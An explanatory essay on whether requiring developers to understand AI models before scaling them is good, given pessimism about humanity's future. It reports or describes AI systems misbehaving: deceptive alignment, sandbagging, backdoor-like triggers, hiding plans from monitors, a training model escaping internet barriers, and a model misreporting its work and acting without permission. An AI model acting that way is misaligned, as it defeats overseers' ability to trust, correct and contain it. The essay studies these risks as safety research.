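# Pessimism about the long-term future and requirements to understand AI models before scaling them

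## The question and the argument behind it

An understanding requirement is a rule that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may not train or deploy a more powerful model until it can show that it understands what its models are doing and why. The idea responds to how companies make these models. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing out the steps by which it reaches an answer, so they can watch its behavior without knowing what goes on inside. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed testing how well developers understand their models, with stricter tests for more capable ones, and a legislature could turn a proposal like his into law.

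Advocates mainly hope that such a law would lower the chance of misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals humans did not intend gain lasting control, whether or not every human dies. They worry most about AI extinction risk, the probability that misaligned AI causes human extinction. Some philosophers and researchers question the common assumption that a lower chance of human extinction is good, because they fear what humanity would do if it survived.

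Suppose a legislator who shares this fear has to vote on a bill that contains an understanding requirement. She accepts that the bill would make human extinction less likely. But she also thinks people might carry factory farming to other planets, or exploit huge numbers of digital minds (computer-based systems whose experiences matter morally), if such minds are possible. Her colleagues tell her the bill could save humanity's future. She wants to know what that future would contain before she counts saving it in the bill's favor.

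The legislator's question is about expected value. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* gives the standard rule that the morally best of several risky options is the one with the highest probability-weighted sum of value. A human-controlled future is a long-term future steered by humans, their descendants, or AI systems that do what humans want. Suppose, for illustration, that such a future has an 80 percent chance of going well, which she scores at +10, and a 20 percent chance of containing enormous suffering, which she scores at −100. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, which is negative even though she believes the future will probably go well. The sign of an action is whether its expected effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of its size.

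The 20 percent chance in this example is a suffering risk, or s-risk, which means a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, points out that someone who is optimistic about the long-term future overall may still think that avoiding the worst cases comes first.

The legislator's scores contain a moral judgment as well as a forecast. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering special moral priority over creating happiness or other goods. Someone who holds such a view may score the bad outcome far lower than a neighbor who agrees with her about every fact. Future pessimism is the overall verdict that a human-controlled future has negative expected value, or that its sign is too uncertain to call positive. A person can reach that verdict by weighing happiness and suffering equally and expecting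 a great deal of misery, or by expecting much less misery but thinking that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for it.

### The argument in five premises

The legislator's doubt about the bill rests on five premises, the last of which she draws from the other four:

1. The requirement mainly lowers AI extinction risk.
2. A lower AI extinction risk makes a human-controlled future more likely.
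3. A human-controlled future could contain vast suffering.
4. What would happen otherwise may be no worse.
5. So the sign of the requirement is uncertain.

A little algebra helps to show how the premises fit together. Let p be the probability of misaligned AI takeover without the requirement, and q the probability with it. Let H be the expected value of a human-controlled future, and A the expected value of whatever follows a takeover. If these are the only two outcomes, and the requirement changes nothing except their probabilities, its expected effect is

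(p − q) × (H − A).

Suppose the requirement cuts the chance of takeover from 10 percent to 9 percent, and the value of a human-controlled future is still −12. If a takeover leaves a universe in which nobody feels anything, A is zero and the effect is 0.01 × (−12) = −0.12. If the AI systems would cause suffering that the legislator scores at −30, the effect is 0.01 × (−12 + 30) = +0.18. The sign changes even though her opinion of humanity is the same in both cases, so she cannot decide how to vote from pessimism about the future alone.

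Premise 1 holds only if the requirement works. Developers must be able to reach the kind of understanding that would expose a dangerous model, regulators must be able to tell real understanding from a convincing report, and companies beyond the law's reach must not build the dangerous systems instead. The word "mainly" also requires the rule's side effects to matter little compared with the change in extinction risk. This is a substantial assumption, because the rule would also slow some projects, redirect research money and perhaps change who builds the most powerful systems. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, argues that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work also prevents global catastrophes that humanity would survive but that would probably make the long-term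 future worse. Whether an understanding requirement has a similar side benefit depends on the details of the rule.

The step in Premise 2 from less extinction to more human control can fail, even though it seems obvious. Humanity might escape misaligned AI and then die in a pandemic or a nuclear war, so lowering AI extinction risk by one percentage point raises the chance of a human-controlled future by somewhat less than one point. AI systems might also take control but leave people alive. A requirement that only postponed a takeover by ten years would change the long-term future very little. The premise is strongest if the arrival of very powerful AI leads to what DiGiovanni calls a persistent state, a condition that lasts for a very long time once the world enters it. Humans who kept control while such AI arrived would then have a good chance of keeping it afterwards.

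Premise 3 is hard to deny as it stands, because it is only a claim about what could happen. The legislator needs the stronger claim that the suffering is probable enough and large enough to rival the good things the same future might contain. DiGiovanni is strongly concerned with s-risks but judges the worst of them to be much less likely than human extinction. The stronger claim also requires vast numbers of beings who can suffer, and people with power who either cause the suffering or do nothing to stop it. DiGiovanni notes that the capacity of digital minds to suffer is philosophically controversial, so a pessimist who includes them relies on an unsettled theory of consciousness as well as a forecast. Finally, the legislator needs a view about how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering, if any amount can.

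Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook, because the word "extinction" suggests an empty universe. That might be roughly right after an asteroid strike, at least for a while, but an AI takeover leaves behind something with goals and resources. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists what a universe without human expansion might contain: wild animals on Earth (some of whose descendants could build their own civilization), perhaps alien societies, and misaligned AI systems that kill humans and then expand across space themselves. Anthis considers it extremely unclear whether aligned or unaligned AI would lead to more total suffering. DiGiovanni warns that AI agents that permanently disempower humans may also cause s-risks. Premise 4 requires only a serious chance that A is at least as high as H, which a person can accept without having any idea which is higher.

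Premises 3 and 4 are claims about what could or may happen, so they can support premise 5 only as a statement of doubt. A person who follows expected value can always settle on a best estimate, however shaky, and it will nearly always be either positive or negative. Calling the sign uncertain therefore means that the estimate switches between positive and negative when she changes assumptions she has no good grounds for choosing between, such as the chance that digital minds can suffer.

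She might also reject expected value as her guide. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew argues that morality does not require anyone to maximize expected value, and perhaps does not even permit it. He favors a risk-sensitive decision theory that gives extra weight to the worse cases. He shows that such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction, even when combined with moral values that usually support the case for survival. So the legislator's attitude to risk can matter as much as her forecast.

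### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone persuaded by the argument might conclude that the requirement is bad, that we don't know whether it is good or bad, or that it is good but not a priority. They would advise the legislator differently in each case.

If the requirement is bad, she should vote against it, other things being equal. But the five premises do not establish that it is bad. To show that, she would have to replace "could contain vast suffering" with a claim that the suffering would outweigh the good, or at least that a human-controlled future is worse in expectation than what a takeover would leave. In the notation above, H − A would have to be negative, and the bill could have no side benefit large enough to make up the difference.

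The argument as stated supports the milder conclusion that we don't know whether the bill's effect on the far future is good or bad. If she accepts this, that effect gives her no reason to vote either way, and she has to decide on other grounds. These include the wish of people alive today not to be killed by AI systems, and the bill's costs and benefits over the next few years.

The last conclusion is about how much effort extinction risk deserves. Anthis holds that reducing it should be a priority only if the expected value of the future is highly positive, not just above zero. This is partly because other projects compete for the same money and people, and partly because he thinks an estimate near zero that rests on weak and speculative evidence should sometimes be treated as zero. He would move resources from population risks, which threaten the number of individuals who will exist, to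 quality risks, which threaten how well their lives go. A legislator who agreed with him could still vote for the requirement, since voting takes little effort. But she would not spend two years of her staff's time getting the bill passed when she could be working on, say, legal protection for digital minds.

Much of the pessimistic literature is about priorities, since its authors write largely for donors and researchers choosing what to work on. The weakest of the three conclusions, that extinction risk should get less money, does not imply the strongest, that extinction would be fine.

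### How the question arose

People have long doubted whether the world is worth having. In a 1931 passage that Anthis quotes, Winston Churchill imagined future nightmares from which the burning up of the earth "might be a merciful deliverance." The modern study of human extinction began from the opposite assumption. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term existential risk for threats that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that advanced technology could sustain a very large population living happy lives across the reachable universe. Anthis puts the number at about 10^38 people for the Virgo supercluster, the concentration of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should above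 all maximize the probability that humanity eventually colonizes space. If those lives were miserable instead of happy, the same reasoning would make colonization a catastrophe.

Beckstead (2013) made the reasoning more explicit in his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He divides history into long periods and treats the value of the whole as approximately the sum of how well each period goes. If the periods are about equally good, the value of the future is roughly proportional to its length, which is why a small increase in the chance of a very long future can count for so much. But he also assumes that a period in which things go worse makes history as a whole go worse, so a future of bad periods would become worse the longer it lasted. He lists whether the expected value of the future is negative among the questions his thesis leaves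 unanswered, and names Derek Parfit, Bernard Williams and Arthur Schopenhauer as serious people who had wondered whether the world's suffering and injustice outweigh its good. He was inclined to think that human well-being had risen for centuries and that the expected value was positive, but he called the question open and wrote that "stronger arguments pointing in either direction would be welcome."

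Researchers with suffering-focused views were raising objections by 2006, when Brian Tomasik wrote about the seriousness of extreme suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering later took up the subject. The wider argument took place mostly among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Anthis raised the question on the movement's online forum in 2016, and he remembers long Facebook threads about it from around that time. In 2018 he published a detailed essay arguing that widening the circle of beings people care about was a higher priority than reducing extinction risk through work on AI. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz then defended the value of reducing extinction risk, and Anthony DiGiovanni replied to them in 2021. In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill devoted a book chapter to the question,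 and Anthis returned to it at length.

*Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, suggests that human extinction may be the lesser evil. They wrote it for a competition in criticizing accepted ideas and had committed to the negative side before they began, so it is more useful as a collection of objections than as evidence of which side has the stronger case.

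The debate stayed small, even among longtermists, whose priorities depended on the answer. Longtermists hold that most of what matters morally about our actions is their effect on the distant future. Anthis guessed in 2022 that more than 90 percent of the longtermists he had raised the question with had never considered it before, though this was his impression from those conversations rather than a survey result.

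## What an understanding requirement would demand and change

Premise 1 of the legislator's argument is that an understanding requirement mainly lowers AI extinction risk. Whether it does depends on what developers would have to prove. The proposal goes back to *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger 2023). Outside groups had begun testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and running without human help. Hubinger welcomed those tests but doubted that observing a model's behavior would be enough to show that its goals were safe. He wanted evaluators to also check whether the developer could explain what sort of model its training had produced and why.

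Hubinger wanted to require more understanding of more capable models, without tying developers to a single research method. A developer might rely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or on a well-supported argument about what the model's training process tends to produce. Either way, the understanding had to be good enough to catch dangerous failures, and he wasn't sure anyone had ever understood a model that well.

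Later that year Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, gave a simplified example of how tests could control the training of larger models. A developer first measures what its current models can do and projects the trend to the next one. If the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, training can go ahead. If it could, the developer needs good evidence that the model would not try, and does not train a larger model without that evidence. Understanding matters at this last step because Hubinger thought tests of behavior could not settle what a powerful model would try to do.

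### Why good behavior is weak evidence of good goals

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, while an alignment evaluation tests when it would try. Behavioral tests are much more trustworthy for measuring capability, because an evaluator can use training to elicit the model's abilities.

Suppose someone suspects a model is hiding its programming skill. They can divide a set of solved problems in half, train the model on one half and test it on the other. Training changes the model whenever it gives a wrong answer, so a model that was failing on purpose will normally stop failing. Hubinger expects this method to stay reliable until models are well beyond human ability. The method works less well without worked solutions, when they can only score the model's own attempts, because they have nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

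Training cannot reveal a model's goals in the same way. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a model that behaves well in training only because good behavior serves some other aim. Such a model already gives the answers that training rewards, so further training puts no pressure on it to change. If the evaluator trained it to accept being shut down, she would learn only that it can behave that way, not what it would do when left alone. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares looking for deceit through behavior to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. He thinks such questions can be informative but are obviously unreliable.

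Running more tests does not fully solve this. Hubinger borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves perfectly unless it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers cannot check what the model would do then, because they cannot produce the factors. Real models may never do anything so exotic, but the example shows that a model could change its behavior only in response to a signal that testers cannot fake.

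Even tests of ability leave some doubt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which studies models that deliberately perform below their ability, still recommends training on the task as the short-term remedy. But that training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

Ordinary tests do catch some misaligned models. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes press reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these problems by testing, but a deceptively aligned model would have behaved better in the tests, and OpenAI might have released it.

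How much an understanding requirement adds to behavioral testing therefore depends largely on how likely deceptive alignment is. Hubinger thinks it is quite likely. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world settings. He added that some people found the theoretical case compelling while others found it laughable, and that he could sympathize with both. If the skeptics are right, tougher behavioral tests might provide most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

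### What could count as understanding

**Predicting behavior in advance.** A regulator could describe new situations and have the developer write down what its model will do in each before anyone tests it. This is appealing because whether a model will turn against its operators when it gets the chance is also a question about future behavior. But Hubinger points out that a developer could pass by training a similar model and copying down what that one does, without learning anything about why either model behaves as it does.

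The regulator could forbid developers from using any AI system whose behavior they can't already predict. That rules out the easiest workaround, although a team might still combine several systems it understands into one that it doesn't. A more serious problem is that success on the test may not carry over to the dangerous case. A very capable model might continue passages of web text almost perfectly, but do so to serve a hidden goal. A forecaster who knows web text well could predict the model's behavior in test after test, then be completely wrong when it detects an opportunity to act on that goal. The regulator might make the test harder by switching off parts of the model first, so that knowing web text would no longer be enough, but she could still test the model only in situations she can create.

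**Explaining internal mechanisms** requires the developer to identify the parts of the model that produce a behavior and show how they work together. In Amodei's example, a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers can watch activity that represents Dallas trigger activity that represents Texas. That activity combines with the concept of a capital to produce Austin. Researchers call the parts that represent concepts "features" and the connected groups that carry out such steps "circuits".

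A regulator would need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Redwood Research developed one such method, called causal scrubbing. Roughly, researchers state which internal activity matters for a behavior, swap out the activity that should make no difference, and check whether the model still behaves the same. Hubinger objects that a developer could declare the entire model relevant to everything. Nothing would then be swapped out, so the behavior would not change and the empty explanation would pass. A commenter on his post reported that Redwood was trying to fix this by penalizing larger explanations and letting an adversary look for important parts that the explanation had left out.

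Even a compact explanation may cover only what the model usually does. Hubinger wants guarantees about the worst case, because a model that is harmless on nearly every input can still be catastrophic on one. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* also acknowledges that the field has no adequate notion of "explanation" for complex models, and suggests looking for something weaker than mathematical proof.

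In an auditing game, one team secretly trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which the flaw was, for instance, a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Hubinger objects that a game like this tests the tools. A team that finds planted flaws in twenty practice models has shown that its methods can work, but it may still not understand the model the company wants to release.

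In *AuditBench*, Conmy and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a standard test. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools to see which tools helped it most.

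The results cast some doubt on whether looking inside a model would settle the matter. Interpretability tools could help, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other AI models to write many different prompts for the model being tested. An expert human might have got more out of the interpretability tools than the agent did. Planted quirks may also be easier to reveal by questioning than the disguised goals that worry Hubinger, so the results are only indirect evidence about those goals.

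How the researchers planted a behavior also had a large effect on how easily auditors found it. Flaws from training on synthetic documents were easier to find than flaws from training on demonstrations, and better training against discovery made the auditor's job harder still. A company's result could therefore depend on how the regulator prepared the test models, and nobody knows which preparation best resembles the way a dangerous goal would arise by accident.

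Hubinger later suggested a more modest standard, after a conversation with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Companies would have to explain each failure after it happened. A developer that could explain exactly why every past failure happened might understand its models well enough to prevent a future catastrophe. The proposal depends on AI developing slowly enough for the early failures to be survivable. It is also the easiest of these standards to enforce, because the regulator starts from a real incident.

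### From the rule to a lower risk of extinction

Suppose a law requires a developer to meet one of these standards before starting its next large model. The extinction risk falls if meeting the standard exposes a dangerous goal that other tests would have missed, and the developer then removes that goal instead of hiding it. The risk may also fall because the rule gives people more time, or because it makes companies put more money and people into understanding their models.

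Removing the goal is difficult because a developer who sees only the bad behavior can train against it and may end up with a model that has learned to conceal it. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 try to guard against a version of this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), they advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to leave its plans out of that reasoning. With good interpretability, a developer could also check whether the goal had been removed. Amodei compares this to a doctor who takes a scan, prescribes a drug and then scans again to see whether it worked.

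OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted some delay without an understanding requirement. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding." In September a model in training got around the barriers that kept it off the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

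Time helps only if people use it to make models safer. During the postponement, dozens of Anthropic's technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and other safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to join them, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A requirement would give every company it covered a commercial reason to do the same, since none could build its next product otherwise. Hubinger saw this as a large part of the attraction, and thought a good standard could direct far more safety research than people in his field could do themselves.

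Money spent on interpretability would have other effects too. Amodei hopes that researchers who can see inside models will be able to block the tricks people use to get dangerous information out of them, which would reduce the threat from human attackers as well as from misaligned AI. He also expects better interpretability to allow AI to be used where its opacity now rules it out, such as in mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain. So a rule meant to slow the largest models could spread AI into more of the economy. He adds that interpretability may help people judge whether AI systems are sentient. Nobody has measured how these side effects compare with the change in extinction risk.

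An understanding requirement could leave most of the risk in place, as an invented example shows. Suppose p, the chance of a misaligned AI takeover without the requirement, is 10 percent, with 8 points coming from developers the rule covers and 2 from developers it doesn't. If the standard exposes half of the danger among covered developers, or 4 points, and they truly fix half of what they find, the risk falls by 2 points. That makes q, the chance of takeover with the requirement, 8 percent.

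That still leaves 4 points of danger in models that passed. Because these models are certified, their developers may give them more access to computers and supervise them less. If this increases the missed danger by a quarter, it adds 1 point. Suppose also that developers outside the rule gain ground and become more reckless, which adds half a point. Then q is 10 − 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 9.5 percent, and most of the benefit is gone. If certification instead increases the missed danger by half, it adds 2 points, and q rises to 10.5 percent, which is higher than it would be without the requirement.

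Hubinger worried that behavioral tests could create this kind of false confidence. He thought that if society equated passing them with being safe, it could become nearly impossible to get companies to work on deception itself. A weak test of understanding could do as much damage, perhaps more, because "we understand this model" sounds more reassuring than "this model passed our tests."

Developers outside the rule are a separate problem, because better science would not bring them under it. A national law doesn't cover companies in other countries, and companies can leave a voluntary standard. Amodei argued in 2025 that limits on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. If the United States and China reached very powerful AI at the same time, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially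 impossible. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That could ease competitive pressure among the three, but would do little about a rival that never joined.

### How close practice has come

Interpretability has made progress but remains far from meeting Hubinger's standard. Amodei reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

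Dario Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* points out the same mismatch and warns that it will leave policymakers with hard choices.

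Some researchers doubt that interpretability will ever be dependable enough. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* replies to the kind of case Amodei makes, and its author used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The *AuditBench* results from February 2026 give this doubt some support, since the agent did better without looking inside the model. An understanding requirement could still work if interpretability falls short, because Hubinger never meant to require interpretability in particular. But it would need another source of understanding, and none of the alternatives is ready either.

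Companies have moved toward written safety arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures kill people. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

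The guidelines come close to Hubinger's idea in places. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜淑情, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review is supposed to work. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. After a serious incident, researchers have to run experiments to find out how the training produced the bad behavior, and OpenAI has to publish what they learn. This requirement is roughly the after-the-fact standard that Hubinger and Olah discussed.

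But the safety case rests mainly on other evidence, which covers how the company trains for alignment, confines the model and watches for trouble. A developer can do all of that without knowing why a model has the goals it does. The company writes the case, and its own leaders hold the vetoes. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends safety reviews to each stage from research to public release. It says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what its models can access.

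OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) also suggests that developers across the industry should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably an overseer can spot unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

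Monitorability is a weaker demand than understanding. A monitor may catch a model that writes down its plan to cheat, even if nobody knows where the plan came from, but it can miss a model that leaves the plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

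Amodei has changed his mind about legislation more than about interpretability. In 2025 he opposed a law requiring companies to scan their models, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do." He preferred that they publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out five principles for binding rules. He wants risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, and limits on how quickly companies can use new models to build their successors.

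Amodei's last principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, comes closest to an understanding requirement. As InfoCom describes it, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The developer would have to show better safeguards but would not have to explain why its model behaves as it does. Amodei still rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. Some of his critics want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

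The rules that companies already follow are milder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It describes processes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from models that the company has released and, in some cases, from models it uses internally. As described, these processes don't require OpenAI to understand its current model before training a larger one. US federal legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

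A legislator who wanted a true understanding requirement would therefore have to write the test herself and decide how hard to make it. If she demanded the reliable scan that Amodei hopes for, her bill could halt the largest training runs for years, since in 2025 he expected such a scan to arrive between 2030 and 2035. If she accepted what companies can show today, they could keep building, but the bill would add little to the safety documents that OpenAI has already begun to write.

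## How a future under human control could contain vast suffering

Premise 3 of the legislator's argument is that a human-controlled future could contain vast suffering. People might go on farming animals in enormous numbers or exploit digital minds, causing suffering as a side effect of getting something else they want. In a conflict, they might also use advanced technology to deliberately hurt whatever their enemies care about.

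Suffering can be vast even in a future where most lives go well. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million were miserable, there would be 10^19 miserable minds, about 90 million times the number of humans who have ever lived. Sotala and Gloor would count this as a suffering risk even if everyone else were happy. Premise 3 requires no more suffering than this, whether or not the happy lives could make up for the miserable ones.

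### Will animal farming last?

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Most were chickens, and ducks alone outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined. Governments record fish by weight, so researchers must estimate how many die. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives an estimate of about 130 billion farmed fish for 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion.

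Most farmed animals live on factory farms. The term has no single definition, but US regulators look for operations that confine large numbers of animals for at least 45 days a year. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) relies on estimates by the Sentience Institute, a research group that Anthis co-founded. These estimates suggest that about 23 billion land animals, or 74 percent of those farmed worldwide, are on factory farms at any one time. Including farmed fish raises the share to 94 percent.

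The figure for the United States is 99 percent, and it is the most reliable of the three because it comes from the national farm census. The global estimate for land animals depends on older, poorly documented assumptions. The estimate that includes fish assumes that most fish farms are intensive.

The amount of suffering depends not only on the number of animals but also on what they can feel and how people treat them. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council, which argued in 2004 that people should regard at least all vertebrates, which include fish, as capable of feeling pain. Most farms kill fish with little or no concern for their welfare, usually by leaving them to suffocate in air or in a slurry of ice.

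The number of animals farmed and killed for food is still rising. Faunalytics reports that the number of land animals slaughtered grew by 1.85 percent in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population. The number of farmed fish killed each year rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019, according to Fishcount. Aquaculture production first passed 100 million tonnes in 2024, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Aquaculture production passes 100 million tonnes for first time, says FAO* (2026), and UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026) reports that farms now supply most of the fish people eat.

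The OECD's *Meat* forecasts that world meat consumption will grow by 12 percent by 2035, with poultry growing by 20 percent and beef by 8 percent. One cow yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so a shift toward poultry makes the number of animals rise faster than the weight of meat. However, consumption per person is projected to grow less than half as much as it did over the previous decade.

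Farms have recently killed roughly 220 billion land animals and fish a year. At that rate, they would kill about 2 × 10^17 animals in a million years, which is far more than people have farmed so far but only about a fiftieth of the number of miserable minds in the example above. Even that total would require people to keep wanting meat from live animals long after learning to make it in other ways. Farming could grow much larger if settlers took it to other planets, but they would have to supply every animal with food, water and air.

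The best reason to expect factory farming to fade is that hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer. Sotala and Gloor quote West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy." People keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to produce meat. If companies could grow meat from cells for less, the same demand for cheap food would put the farms out of business.

So far, the market evidence for this hope is mixed. US shops sold 10 percent less plant-based meat and seafood by value in 2025 than in 2024, according to AgFunderNews' *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages*, although worldwide sales rose by 8 percent. Investors put $450 million into plant-based food companies in 2025, down from $3.6 billion in 2021.

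Politics may also keep farms going after they stop being the cheapest option. Florida banned meat grown from cells in 2024, and its governor promised to "save our beef." WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026) reports that the court upheld the ban in March 2026, by which time six other states had passed their own. Supporters of these laws are defending a way of life as well as a cheap product, a motive missing from West's argument. But the bans in Texas and Indiana expire in 2027, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, and a few years of bans are weak evidence about what people will eat in a thousand years.

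Moral concern could end animal farming too. DiGiovanni points to a long trend of people extending concern to more kinds of beings, and the OECD expects worries about animal welfare to help slow the growth of meat consumption in rich countries. Yet slaughter has grown for decades as this concern spread. Replacing beef with chicken for the sake of the climate also causes more animals to die.

Animal farming probably won't last into the distant future in anything like its present form. It is an inefficient way to make food, and people with far better technology would have little reason to take it across space. Farming matters to the case for pessimism about the long-term future mainly as evidence of how people behave.

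### What farming suggests about other powerless beings

Farming may show how people treat beings who are useful to them and cannot fight back. The transatlantic slave trade is another example. Advances in seafaring made it possible, and Sotala and Gloor note that ships carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. DiGiovanni observes that slaveholders wanted labor and mostly allowed suffering rather than aiming to cause it, except when they used corporal punishment. They allowed it because they gave their victims little or no moral consideration.

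This pattern could continue after factory farming ends. Suppose every supermarket switched to cell-grown chicken next year because it cost a dollar less. Shoppers would stop paying for factory farms, but they would have given up nothing for the chickens' sake. If they later had a chance to profit from some other being that suffered, they might care as little about it as they had about chickens.

The decline of slavery provides some evidence on both sides. Sotala and Gloor, following West, note that machines reduced the demand for forced labor by doing the work more cheaply. That suggests technology caused part of the decline that people often attribute to conscience. But campaigners, many of whom had nothing to gain personally, also won legal bans on slavery, so concern for the powerless can change laws.

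Anthis notes two ways to read the evidence from farming. The suffering is a by-product that nobody set out to create, so it might give little reason to fear a future in which people have more control over their surroundings. But humans could end factory farming and have chosen not to, so in that sense the suffering is intentional. The second reading seems more accurate for wealthy countries, where most people could easily eat something else.

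People might still treat digital minds better than they treat chickens. Many people spend a lot of money looking after their pets, so being powerless doesn't always lead to mistreatment. An engineer might also be able to build a digital worker that never suffers, whereas a farmer can't remove the capacity for pain from a living chicken. And a digital mind could ask for better treatment in plain language. The analogy gives reason to expect neglect when decent treatment is costly, but the legislator can't use it to work out how costly decent treatment would be for digital minds.

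### Exploited digital minds

If AI systems were digital minds, they could quickly outnumber humans and farm animals. Chickens take weeks to raise and cows take years, but once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle. Better chips let it run more copies for the same money.

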